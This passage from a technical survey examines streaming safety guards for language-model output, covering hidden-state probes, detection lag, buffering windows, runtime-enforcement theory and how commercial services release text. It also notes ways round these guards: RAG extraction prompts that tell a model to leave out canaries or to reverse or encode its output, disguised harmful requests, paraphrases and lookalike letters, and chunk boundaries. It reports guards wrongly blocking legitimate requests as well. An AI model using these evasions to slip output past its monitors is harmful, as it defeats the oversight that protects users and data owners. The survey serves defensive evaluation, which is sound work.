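A forecast also quantifies the risks of stopping too early or too late. If 30% of the plausible continuations of a prefix are harmful, stopping there is wrong 70% of the time and waiting is wrong 30% of the time. Better training can't remove this error, because whether the text will become harmful isn't determined until the model writes more. The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations, since models that refuse readily make a prefix look safer than it would be with a more compliant model.

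### Reading the model's hidden states

A guard can avoid processing the text a second time by using the hidden states that the generating model has already computed. The simplest such guard is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h_t by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b),

where w holds the weights and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *ADTGuard*, from Wei and colleagues, is more elaborate. For each token it selects four of the model's layers to read, and it carries a running state forward from one token to the next.

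These guards add little running time. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) describes a probe on a single middle layer that takes less than a millisecond per token and reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions, though its designers put speed ahead of accuracy. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model. ADTGuard takes 2.33 milliseconds per token on an 8-billion-parameter model, which made a request with 1,024 output tokens take about 12% longer. However, Kavumba and colleagues point out that a probe needs access to the model's internals and works only with the model it was made for. A company that builds on another firm's API usually can't use one.

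Probes face the same shortage of token labels. The easy solution is to copy the answer's label onto all its tokens, which teaches the probe that an innocent opening is harmful whenever the rest of the answer is. Wei and colleagues trained ADTGuard this way and got 137 false alarms and 10 misses on their test set. Their own method starts with copied labels and then revises them after each pass through the training data, using the target

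q_t = β + (1 − β) · c_t

for each token of a harmful answer. Here c_t is the share of the total rise in the guard's own risk score that had occurred by token t during the previous pass, and β falls from 1 to 0 over the course of training. Tokens that come before the rise therefore end up with low targets. False alarms dropped to 38, misses went up to 31, and F1 improved from 87.7 to 93.6.

Anthropic's probes also learn from labels for whole exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the probe's raw score over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one spurious spike doesn't make an exchange look harmful. They also weight the training towards the tokens that matter most, so the probe can rate an early prefix harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful. When the probe flags an exchange, the system passes it to a more accurate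 combination of classifiers instead of refusing at once. In a trial on production traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower job than a general guard's.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes many false alarms to systems that judge text by its highest token score, because a single alarming keyword can then decide the result. Its probe requires several stretches of text to support a harmful verdict. With false alarms allowed on 1% of benign exchanges, this improved detection by 35.55% over strong streaming probes. In a live stream, evidence from several stretches takes longer to arrive than evidence from one word, so such methods increase the detection lag, which is the number of tokens between the start of the harmful text and the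 point at which the guard has enough evidence to flag it.

Fang and colleagues take the hidden states from a guard instead of from the generating model. They reason that a full-text guard must build up its verdict as it reads, so signs of risk should already be present at each token. NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature j, the researchers compare its average activation μ in unsafe and safe examples, relative to the spread σ in each group:

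s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe).

The method keeps the features with the highest scores, typically 32. At each token, the guard adds up the activations of those features, weighted by s_j, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. The method needs labelled examples of complete exchanges, but not labels for individual tokens.

NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 F1 on the three public benchmarks of answers, against 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard. The entire lead came from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no other guard, streaming or full-text, got above 64. NExT-Guard lost to the best rival on BeaverTails, 81.2 to 84.6, and the two nearly tied on Aegis 2.0. Such a large gap on one dataset may come more from how well a guard fits that dataset's labels than from better streaming.

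### What "early" means

Li and colleagues' figure of 18% is how much of the answer their monitor had read when it stopped, which doesn't show whether the harm had started by then. A guard that stops at 18% is late if the harm began at 5%. If the harm began at 60%, the guard reacted to something other than harm in the text.

Fang and colleagues tested this by having people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, then comparing where the unsafe content began with where three guards fired. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor fired near the beginning far more often than unsafe content began there, so in many cases they must have fired before any harm appeared. NExT-Guard's alarms followed the human marks closely. The researchers had picked answers in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. They also compared overall distributions, which can match even when individual alarms are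 in the wrong place, but the two older guards' bias towards the start is still clear.

The Qwen team's own test seems to show the opposite, but a guard that ignored the content of the answers could have scored higher on it. People marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first alarm fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. Kavumba and colleagues, who used the same answers, note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of cases, so raising an alarm during the first sentence of every answer would score 91%.

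The same problem affects the timing results for StreamGuard. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, so an alarm at the first word always qualifies. By this measure, StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the answers and late for 2.5%, and it missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%, so the test does show that StreamGuard misses fewer. But every answer in the set is unsafe, so false alarms can't occur, and the reported F1 of 97.5 only restates the recall of 95.1%.

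Unsafe content is harder to detect in longer, less orderly text. The Qwen team also tested the guard on 569 samples that included a model's reasoning before its answer. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens (roughly 96 words) in about 66.8% of them.

### How much of it is a judgement of the prompt?

A guard that reads both the prompt and the answer can do well on many test sets before the model has written anything. In FineHarm, all but 160 of the harmful answers followed harmful prompts. The table compares the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier, run on prefixes, with a rule that flags all answers to harmful prompts and no others. The rule's figures come from Li and colleagues' counts for the whole collection, and the classifier's come from the tenth they set aside for testing.

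| | Rule based on the prompt alone | 7-billion classifier on prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, harmful answers | 67.5 | 67.9 |
| Recall, harmful answers | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Precision, benign answers | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| Recall, benign answers | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| Macro F1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

All five numbers match to within a point. The classifier and the rule could have made their mistakes on different answers and reached similar totals by coincidence, but more likely the classifier was mostly judging the prompt.

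The Streaming Content Monitor, which scores 97.45, clearly takes the answer into account, but it may not need much of it. In FineHarm, benign answers to harmful prompts average 163 words, compared with 416 for the harmful ones. Many of the short answers are probably refusals, which are easy to recognise from their opening words. A guard could score well, and stop early, by checking whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model has started to refuse. This would work for answers that are harmful throughout, but not when the answer to a harmless question becomes harmful halfway. FineHarm contains too few such cases to affect the overall score much.

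Probes on hidden states could take the same shortcut. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that a model's internal state after reading the prompt, before it writes anything, can be used to predict whether it will refuse or give in to an attempt to bypass its safeguards. The prediction was harder for longer outputs. So a probe that fires on the first few tokens may be using information from the prompt to predict what the model will write. That prediction can be useful, but it isn't evidence that the text so far is harmful.

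Some designs try to judge the intent of the prompt separately from the safety of the answer. The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) scores each separately, and PGuard sets a separate threshold for each score. Separate scores don't fully solve the problem, because the hidden state at each token of the answer also carries information about the prompt. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) addresses this more directly by comparing the path of the hidden states with safe behaviour on the same kind of prompt and checking for drift towards an unsafe continuation.

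Wang and colleagues ran small guards from the Qwen3Guard family on GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but legitimate requests. The guard that saw only the prompt wrongly blocked 26.2% on average, compared with 17.1% for the guard that also saw the finished answer and 28.4% for the streaming guard. The streaming guard was better at catching disguised harmful requests, which succeeded 17.2% of the time against it, 30.3% against the full-text guard, and 55.7% against the prompt-only guard. Reading the answer therefore affected the streaming guard's decisions, but mainly by making it block more.

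### Taking a second look

FreoStream, Wang and colleagues' own system, reduces false alarms by checking each alarm before acting on it. When a streaming guard with 0.6 billion parameters flags a token, a second copy of the same model, with a small set of extra trained weights, writes a summary of how the answer will probably continue. It then reasons about the prefix and the predicted continuation together and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe.

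Wrongful blocking fell from 28.4% to 7.2% with GPT-4o as the generating model, and from 19.4% to 9.4% with DeepSeek-R1. The second check accounts for nearly all of this drop, since the GPT-4o rate was 28.7% without it. It let through slightly more harmful material, with disguised requests succeeding 12.5% of the time with the second check and 12.0% without it. The complete system still beat the original guard's 17.2%, because the researchers had also retrained the first stage. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, so the exact rates depend on which refusals it classified as wrongful.

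The second check takes time because the checking model may write up to 1,024 tokens of its own. Generation continues during the check, so the service must either hold back the new text or release it before the alarm is resolved. Each second check also relies on a guess about how the answer will continue. If that guess is wrong, the system may have cleared a passage for reasons that no longer apply.

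### Why a guard is not a checksum

A guard's verdict can change with every new sentence, whereas a frame's checksum gives one final result at the end. Wei and colleagues train their guard to avoid lowering its risk score as an answer proceeds, which makes the scores steadier but doesn't make the early ones more accurate.

Most streaming systems also act on the first alarm, so later text can't overturn it. Once the service has stopped the model, nobody finds out how the answer would have ended. To count false alarms, an operator has to let the model finish some flagged answers out of the user's sight, or run the guard for a while without acting on its alarms.

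Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If a guard wrongly flags a safe prefix with probability a, and an answer goes through n independent checks, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If a is 0.5% and there are 16 checks, the formula gives 7.7%. The table applies the formula to a safe answer of 400 tokens. Its last column shows the highest error rate each check could have if the operator wanted to stop no more than 0.5% of safe answers overall.

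| Guard runs every | Checks | Safe answers stopped at a = 0.5% | Error rate per check needed for 0.5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens (once, at the end) | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 tokens | 4 | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| 25 tokens | 16 | 7.7% | 0.031% |
| 10 tokens | 40 | 18.2% | 0.013% |
| 1 token | 400 | 86.5% | 0.0013% |

Real checks aren't independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. A guard that accepts a text at token 100 will probably accept it at token 101. If the errors all fell on the same answers, 16 checks would stop 0.5% of safe answers, the same as one check. They would stop at most 8%, or 16 times 0.5%, if no two errors fell on the same answer. Independent checks would stop nearly that many, and a real guard stops fewer. Repeated checks can still stop many more safe answers than a single check, as they did with Li and colleagues' classifiers, though the unfamiliarity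 of unfinished text added to the errors there.

Overlap between checks also weakens the usual remedy of requiring two flagged tokens in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. A misleading phrase tends to raise the score for several tokens in a row, so the second flag often repeats the first mistake. If errors were independent, the rule would cut the last row's figure from 86.5% to about 1%.

Even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong stops when harm is rare. About 44% of the answers in FineHarm are harmful. If only one answer in a thousand were harmful, the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor would make far more wrong stops than right ones, assuming it still caught 97.2% of harmful answers and flagged 2.3% of benign ones, as it did in its test. Out of 100,000 answers, it would stop 97 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,300 benign ones, so roughly 96% of its stops would be mistakes.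 By contrast, nearly every frame that fails its checksum on a healthy network is damaged.

Adding another guard helps only if it makes different mistakes. Several of the newer systems rely on Qwen3Guard. Its full-text version scored the continuations used to train StreamGuard, NExT-Guard uses that version's hidden states, and FreoStream starts from the streaming version. Agreement among these systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among guards with separate origins. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on the generating model's hidden states and a separate text classifier picked up partly different signals, and that combining them could resist attacks better than using either alone.

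## How much text to hold back before release

A guard usually flags a harmful passage only after part of it has been generated. If the start of the passage is still in the lookahead window at that point, the reader sees none of it. The window therefore has to be at least as many tokens long as the guard's delay, which has no known upper limit for some kinds of harm.

### Deriving the exposure

Suppose an answer has its onset at token s and the detection lag is d tokens, so the guard has enough evidence to flag the answer at token s + d. The guard then takes t seconds to return its verdict, and in that time a model running at v tokens per second writes another v·t tokens. When the alarm arrives, the newest token is about number s + d + v·t. The service has released everything up to that point except the last w tokens, which are still in the window. The exposure, meaning the harmful text that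 got out, is therefore about

exposure = max(0, d + v·t − w).

If the lag is 30 tokens, the guard takes 0.1 seconds to run and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 20-token window releases 30 + 5 − 20 = 15 harmful tokens, or about 11 words. A 35-token window releases none but delays the first words by 0.7 seconds. If the guard runs only at intervals, the lag also includes the wait for its next check, which averages about 12 tokens when the guard runs every 25 tokens.

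A faster model needs a longer window in tokens because it writes more while the guard is working. But the window can be shorter in seconds, because the smallest delay that prevents exposure is d/v + t, which falls as v rises.

Under full buffering, w covers the whole answer, so exposure is zero for every answer the guard flags, provided the service waits for the last verdict before releasing anything. A service with a short window also needs to wait for the last verdict before releasing the end of an answer. If it empties the window as soon as the model stops, it may release text that the guard is still checking.

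The formula assumes that the service releases text on schedule unless an alarm stops it, so a slow guard increases exposure. A service can instead hold each token until the guard has cleared that token and the m tokens after it. If the guard slows down, the window grows and the reader waits longer, but no unchecked text goes out. Guard time drops out of the formula, which becomes max(0, d − m). Some exposure can remain, because the guard may clear the opening of a harmful passage before the text contains enough evidence of harm.

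The detection lag varies between answers, so the window has to cover the longest possible lag to prevent exposure in every answer. Fragment-free forwarding has a known maximum, because a normal Ethernet collision always shows up within the first 64 bytes. Whether the lag for text has a maximum depends on what the policy forbids.

### Forbidden strings

For a fixed list of forbidden strings, the most text a system has to hold back is the length of the longest string. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, use this limit to protect services that answer questions from a private document collection. These services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Attackers try to make the model copy the passages out. The defence, CanaryRAG, inserts meaningless strings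 called "canaries" into the passages. No normal answer would contain a canary, so if one appears in the output, the model is copying.

A canary may span several tokens, so the service divides the output into consecutive buffers of L tokens, where L is at least the length of the longest canary. It releases a buffer only after searching that buffer and the next one together. A canary that starts in the first buffer ends before the second buffer does, so the service finds it before releasing any part of it. The reader is never more than two buffers behind the model.

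This worked well against attackers who did not try to avoid the canaries. In one test on a collection of medical conversations, an attack recovered 97.4% of the passages from an undefended system and 1.6% from the defended one. The defence wrongly stopped at most 0.15% of benign queries.

However, the length limit applies only to the exact string. The string search detected 98.2% of ordinary attacks. When the attacker presented the copying as a follow-up to a harmless task, it detected 51.8% of attacks that also told the model to leave the canaries out, and 23.4% of those that asked for the output in a disguised form, such as reversed, encoded or paraphrased. To catch these attacks, Xie and colleagues run a second copy of the model on the same query with an added instruction to print the canaries. If too few appear, something in the query is suppressing them. This raised detection to 94.1%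 and 95.6%, respectively.

The second check is harder to finish while the text is still in the buffer. Unless the canary appears, the service cannot be certain of the result until the second answer is complete. By then, it may have released much of the first answer.

Tokenization is another case where the amount of text held back has a fixed limit. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging neighbouring characters. A new character can change how the characters before it divide into tokens, so a program that tokenizes text as it arrives can't always output a token immediately. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) proves that such a program can output exactly those tokens that no later text could change, and that the maximum length of text it holds back depends only on the token dictionary. An ideal safety buffer would likewise release text as soon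 as nothing later could change the verdict on it.

### Patterns with a gap of any length

Frost (2026) shows in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that a scanner can miss some patterns if it keeps only the last k characters to search with each new piece of text, however large k is. These patterns consist of two fixed parts with any amount of text between them, such as an opening phrase and a closing phrase on the same line. If the gap is longer than k, the scanner has lost the opening phrase by the time the closing one arrives.

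The scanner only has to record that the opening phrase has occurred, though, not keep the old text. A finite automaton can do this. It is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads each character. One state can mean "opening found, closing not yet found", and the machine can stay in that state for any number of characters.

Frost applies this to a production guard that blocks an answer once both patterns in a pair have appeared. A policy can list several such pairs in order of priority. The simplest correct implementation searches the whole answer so far whenever a new chunk arrives. Frost proves that a monitor that keeps only automaton states makes the same decision as this full search at every chunk boundary, up to and including the first block. The result holds for every policy in a defined pattern language, every text and every way of splitting the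 text into chunks.

The main difficulty in the proof is that a match can disappear. The table follows an example with two patterns, the whole words "color" and "shape". The second and third chunks end with a space.

| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found | "shape" found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | color | for now | no | release |
| s | colors | no | no | release |
| color | colors color | yes | no | release |
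| shape | colors color shape | yes | for now | withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" counts as a whole word because the text ends there. The next letter turns it into "colors", which no longer matches. A monitor that recorded the first match permanently would wrongly block the text "colors shape". Frost's monitor treats a match at the end of the text as provisional and confirms it only when the next character arrives.

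It still acts on provisional matches. In the last row it blocks the answer, although the next letter might have been another "s", making the word "shapes". This follows Frost's definition of the policy, in which each decision concerns the text so far. Waiting for one more character would show whether the word had ended, so a one-character window would be enough for this ambiguity.

Frost tested the production policy on 101,653 divided texts, comparing the full search with separate versions of the monitor in two programming languages, and found no mismatch. The monitor took 30 milliseconds in total to process 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, compared with 97 milliseconds for repeated searching, but repeated searching was faster with 512-character chunks. With either method, the guard time t is close to zero.

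The monitor withholds only the chunk that completes a match, so in the example the client already has "colors color" when the monitor blocks the text. Withholding that chunk is enough if a policy forbids naming a patient together with a diagnosis, since neither reveals much alone. It is not enough if the policy looks for an opening phrase and a closing phrase because the material between them is secret, since the client has already received that material. The automaton can detect a pattern with an unlimited gap between its parts without holding any text back, but only full buffering can guarantee that the whole pattern is withheld.

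Frost's proof addresses whether the monitor follows its policy, not whether the policy covers enough. The production policy has four pairs of patterns, and paraphrases or lookalike letters from other alphabets can get past them. Frost founded the company that makes the product, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the tests when the paper appeared.

### When a later sentence changes the meaning

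Suppose a user asks a model to draft a note, and the model writes, "The spare key is behind the shed. The alarm code is the year on the front gate. The dog calms down if you give her a biscuit." The last sentence could show that the note is for a house-sitter ("Thanks for feeding the cat while we're in Spain") or for a burglar ("The owners are in Spain and don't know you're coming").

The two notes are identical until that last sentence. It might come after three lines or after three pages of advice about the boiler, so no fixed window is sure to reach it. Withholding only that sentence doesn't help much, because the reader already has the key and the code. The only known bound on this kind of delay is the maximum length of the answer, and a window that long is full buffering.

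The tokenizer's rule of releasing only output that later text cannot change would be useless for safety checks. Almost any sentence could become part of something harmful depending on what follows, so the service would release almost nothing until the response was complete.

The exposure an evaluation finds in the burglary note depends on where it places the onset. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* places the onset at the first point where the text so far is unsafe by itself. In the note, that would probably be the last sentence, and a guard that caught it at once would have an exposure of zero. An evaluation that looked back from the finished note might place the onset at the alarm code, and the same guard's detection lag would then include all the text from the code to the last sentence. Even when exposure is low under the first definition, the reader may have received something useful.

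Later text can also show that a suspicious sentence is harmless. "Many people put butter on a burn" may look like bad advice until the next sentence explains why they shouldn't. A window can reduce these false alarms by holding the doubtful sentence until the model has written the next one, so the guard can judge the two together.

### What a monitor can enforce

Researchers in runtime enforcement study which rules a monitor can impose on a program while the program runs. Their results apply to streamed text if each token or sentence counts as one step of the program.

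Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch each step of a program and halt it just before a forbidden step. He represents such a monitor as a security automaton. For example, a two-state automaton can prevent a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Schneider proves that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules whose every violation becomes irreparable at some finite point.

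Many reasonable rules for text fall outside this class. For example, a rule might require any answer that states the dose of a medicine to warn about side effects too. An answer that has just stated the dose breaks this rule, but a warning in the next sentence would fix it. If a halting monitor lets the dose through, the model may finish without a warning, but if the monitor stops the answer there, it cuts off answers that were about to include one. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule, though this forbids some acceptable behaviour. Here the stricter rule would be a ban on stating doses. A streaming guard that stops at the first alarming phrase also enforces a stricter rule, and so blocks some acceptable answers.

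A monitor that can hold text back is more powerful. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models it as an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's steps and insert them later. Under the dose rule, it would hold the dose and everything after it. If the warning came, it would release all the held text together. If the answer ended without a warning, the reader would get only the part before the dose.

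Edit automata can enforce any rule on programs that always finish, as long as the rule allows an empty run and a procedure can decide whether a finished run obeys it. Every answer from a language model ends eventually, so this result applies to full buffering. Holding text can therefore enforce rules that halting can't, however fast or accurate the halting monitor is.

The result depends on two assumptions that matter for AI services. First, there must be an exact test of whether the text obeys the rule. A guard provides only an estimate, so buffering enforces that estimate rather than the rule itself. Second, the monitor must be able to suppress any step without affecting later ones. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. Similarly, when a model runs a web search halfway through its answer, the rest of the answer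 depends on the results, so the service can't hold the search request until the answer is complete.

*Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues, 2014) defines how long a monitor may have to wait. At each step, a run is in one of four conditions: certain to obey the rule, obeying it so far, breaking it so far, or certain to break it. A rule is k-step enforceable if no run that was obeying it can spend k or more steps in a row in the "breaking it so far" condition. This k is the closest formal counterpart to Ethernet's 64 bytes.

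The dose rule has no k, because the warning could come anywhere in the rest of the answer, but adding a deadline gives it one. If the warning has to appear within two sentences of the dose, the answer can break the rule "so far" for at most two sentences before the warning appears or the deadline passes, so k is 3. Schneider describes a similar change to rules about access to a shared resource. "Nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, because any wait might still end, but a limit on the number of steps a user may wait is a safety property, and a halting monitor can enforce it.

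When an automaton can check a rule, a program can determine whether a given k is large enough. No automaton defines harm in general, so that calculation isn't possible for it. One alternative is to treat harm as irreversible, which makes it a safety property with a k of 1. Yu and colleagues do this when they label data for SentGuard, on the principle that once part of an answer is unsafe, every longer part of the same answer should be unsafe too. Under that definition, an ideal guard could judge each sentence as it arrived, without looking ahead. Real guards still have a detection lag, and the definition doesn't account for cases like the butter on the burn.

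A buffer may also fill up before the safety check reaches a decision. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that, when its buffer is full, deletes as few steps as possible and warns the user that something is missing. It chooses steps whose removal doesn't affect whether the run will obey the rule. That might suit a stream of sensor readings, but deleting sentences from an explanation could change its meaning. A text service with a full buffer has to release text that hasn't been cleared, stop the answer, or let the buffer grow.

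### Holding back one sentence at a time

SentGuard, with its sentence buffer, is an edit automaton in this sense. Its "sentences" are shorter than ordinary ones because the software ends one at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, even inside decimal numbers and web addresses. They averaged about 10 tokens in the test answers.

The guard is a 4-billion-parameter language model. Yu and colleagues trained it on complete conversations and on partial answers, many of them taken from just before and just after the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, the final version flagged 88.7% of unsafe answers within two chunks, compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on complete conversations. Model size mattered much less than the partial answers did, with versions from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters giving almost identical results on the researchers'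 own test set, StreamSafe.

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two chunks and 7.41% of safe answers at some point. A verdict of "uncertain" counted as a flag. The last column of the table gives the share of safe answers flagged. The StreamSafe figure there is calculated from the overall average.

| Test set | Flagged at first chunk | Within two | Within six | Safe answers flagged |
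|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| SafeRLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 4.8% |

Some results on individual datasets are weaker than the averages. SentGuard did best at catching unsafe answers on SafeRLHF, but it would have interrupted about one safe answer in seven there. On BeaverTails, it had not yet flagged one unsafe answer in six after two chunks, and about one in fifteen after six. Six chunks are roughly 60 tokens, and the unsafe answers in that set average about 90.

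All these figures count chunks from the start of the answer, not from the onset of harm, so like Li and colleagues' 18% figure, they don't measure the detection lag. On SafeRLHF, SentGuard flagged 96.4% of unsafe answers after about 10 tokens, which is seldom enough text to contain much harm. The guard is instructed to judge only the answer, but its input also includes the user's question, which may often be what triggers the flag.

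By contrast, GPT-5.5 flagged 19.1% of unsafe answers on StreamSafe at the first chunk and 88.8% by the sixth when asked for a plain verdict on each partial answer. It may have been slower to detect the harm, or there may often have been none to detect at first. The measure can't distinguish between the two.

The exposure formula could use the number of chunks SentGuard clears between the onset of harmful text and its first alarm. The buffer releases each chunk once the guard clears it, so each of these chunks exposes the reader to about 10 tokens of harmful text. Yu and colleagues marked the first unsafe sentence in their training data, so it should be possible to do the same in test answers and count the cleared chunks. They acknowledge that the buffer reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

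They estimated SentGuard's delays by simulation, using an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and an average guard time of 36 milliseconds per check. If the model pauses after every chunk to wait for a verdict, the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds. SentGuard avoids most of this by checking each chunk while the model writes the next. The added time is then

(M − 1) · max(0, D − c/v) + D,

where M is the number of chunks, D is the time per check, c is the length of a chunk in tokens and v is the model's speed. At 160 tokens per second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so every check except the last is finished before the next chunk is ready. The total delay is 36 milliseconds, and it is the same at lower speeds.

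At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only about 31 milliseconds to generate, so the guard falls slightly further behind with each one. Yu and colleagues report a total delay of 102.5 milliseconds, but their formula gives about 107 milliseconds. The published figure matches 14 short waits instead of 15. The guard starts to fall behind at about 280 tokens per second. Real chunks vary in length, so a run of very short ones could cause brief pauses at lower speeds too.

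### What the wait costs the reader

Those delays apply to the end of the answer, where SentGuard and a single check of the complete text both take 36 milliseconds. SentGuard's advantage is that the first words appear sooner. The next table shows how soon they appear, using the same chunk length, answer length and guard time, and excluding the time the model takes to read the prompt.

| Model speed | First words, no check | First words, one checked chunk | First words, full buffering |
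|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 0.05 s | 0.54 s | 8.0 s |
| 50 tokens/s | 0.02 s | 0.24 s | 3.2 s |
| 160 tokens/s | 0.01 s | 0.10 s | 1.0 s |
| 320 tokens/s | under 0.01 s | 0.07 s | 0.5 s |

A common rule of thumb in interface design is that a response within a tenth of a second feels immediate, while a delay of more than about one second interrupts the user's train of thought. By that standard, holding back one chunk at ordinary speeds causes a noticeable but not disruptive delay. Buffering a short answer in full becomes tolerable at 160 tokens per second. These thresholds are older than AI chat services and are only rough guides. People may accept longer waits from a chatbot, especially if the model already spends several seconds reasoning before it answers.

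Once the first words are on the screen, reading speed matters more than the model's speed. Adults read English prose at very roughly 240 words a minute, which is about 5 tokens a second. After two seconds, a model that writes 50 tokens a second has written 100 tokens and the reader has read about 10, so the guard could pause for several seconds without the reader running out of text.

A service could use this gap to lengthen the window as the answer grows. Suppose it shows the first words after 0.4 seconds and then releases text only at reading speed. When a 400-token answer is complete after eight seconds, the service has released about 40 tokens. The guard can then check the whole answer, and if it passes, the service can show the remaining 360 tokens at once. The full text arrives about as early as it would with ordinary streaming.

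Releasing text at reading speed would help most when the guard takes a long time to flag harmful text. If an answer is harmful from its first token and the guard needs 200 tokens and 0.1 seconds to flag it, a fixed 20-token window lets out about 185 harmful tokens, while releasing text at reading speed lets out about 20. Those 20 tokens may still be enough to reveal a name or a password.

The calculation assumes that people read from beginning to end. Many skim or look for the one line of code they need, and they would notice if the middle of the answer came several seconds late. A service could release text at two or three times reading speed to suit them, but this would increase the exposure correspondingly.

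Early text doesn't help a program that needs the complete answer before it can act, such as one that parses a whole data file. Full buffering delays such a program only by the time of the final check, which was 36 milliseconds in the SentGuard simulation.

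## How deployed services release text and signal a violation

Companies that host language models, or supply guards for them, usually let the developer choose whether to check text before or after releasing it, often through a single setting. This choice determines whether a stop signal reaches the client before or after the harmful text, and therefore whether the client has anything to remove.

### Checking each block before release

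Microsoft's Azure cloud hosts OpenAI's models and runs its own filter on prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the default streaming mode buffers part of the answer, runs the filter on it, and sends it to the client as a block if it passes. If the block fails, the service sends an error instead. Microsoft calls the released text "fully vetted", although the filter can't take into account text that the model hasn't written yet.

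Amazon Web Services (AWS) does the same by default in Bedrock, its service for hosted models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode. For Bedrock agents, which use models for multi-step tasks, the default checking interval is 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Short intervals keep the delay small, but at 50 characters a 400-token answer needs about 32 checks, and each could raise a false alarm. A longer interval means fewer checks but larger blocks of text.

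NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that developers add to their own applications, checks answers in chunks of 200 tokens by default. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the toolkit can read a sentence that crosses the boundary. If the developer turns off the stream_first setting, the toolkit checks each chunk before releasing it. At 50 tokens a second, the first words then appear after four seconds plus the time for the check, about half the wait for a 400-token answer buffered in full.

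In this arrangement, the guard never checks a long answer as a whole. Its second check covers tokens 151 to 400, so it can't connect a phrase at token 260 with one at token 100. Frost found the same weakness in scanners that keep only a fixed amount of recent text. NVIDIA's blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges part of the problem. It says that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but the guard may miss violations that cross chunks, while chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the guard more context.

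### Releasing first and checking afterwards

Azure's other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token as soon as the model generates it and runs the filter in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. That is roughly 250 tokens, or 190 words, which a model generating 50 tokens a second produces in five seconds. In the exposure formula, the window w is zero, and Microsoft's guarantee limits the remaining terms, d + v·t, to about 250 tokens.

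The limit applies only to violations that the filter detects, and it is longer than many complete answers. The unsafe answers in BeaverTails, one of SentGuard's test sets, average about 90 tokens, so such an answer could arrive in full before the signal. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications using the asynchronous mode add their own safeguards, such as redacting flagged text. It advises developers to keep the default mode if their application can't remove text it has already shown, and suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

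Developers have a reason to switch anyway, because text that arrives in blocks looks slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, describes the large blocks as a fault and reports that some users fixed it by changing the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter".

Bedrock's asynchronous mode also sends text immediately. Once the guard finds a problem, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow, but AWS doesn't state how far the guard may lag behind the text. The mode can't mask sensitive information, because the service would have to replace a name or an email address with a placeholder such as {NAME} before sending the text. Developers who need masking must use synchronous mode and accept its delay.

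OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit for developers has only two modes. By default, it shows the answer only after every check has finished. With streaming turned on, it checks the prompt first, then sends the answer straight to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels this "fast but less safe", warns that violating text may appear briefly, and recommends it for low-risk applications where speed matters.

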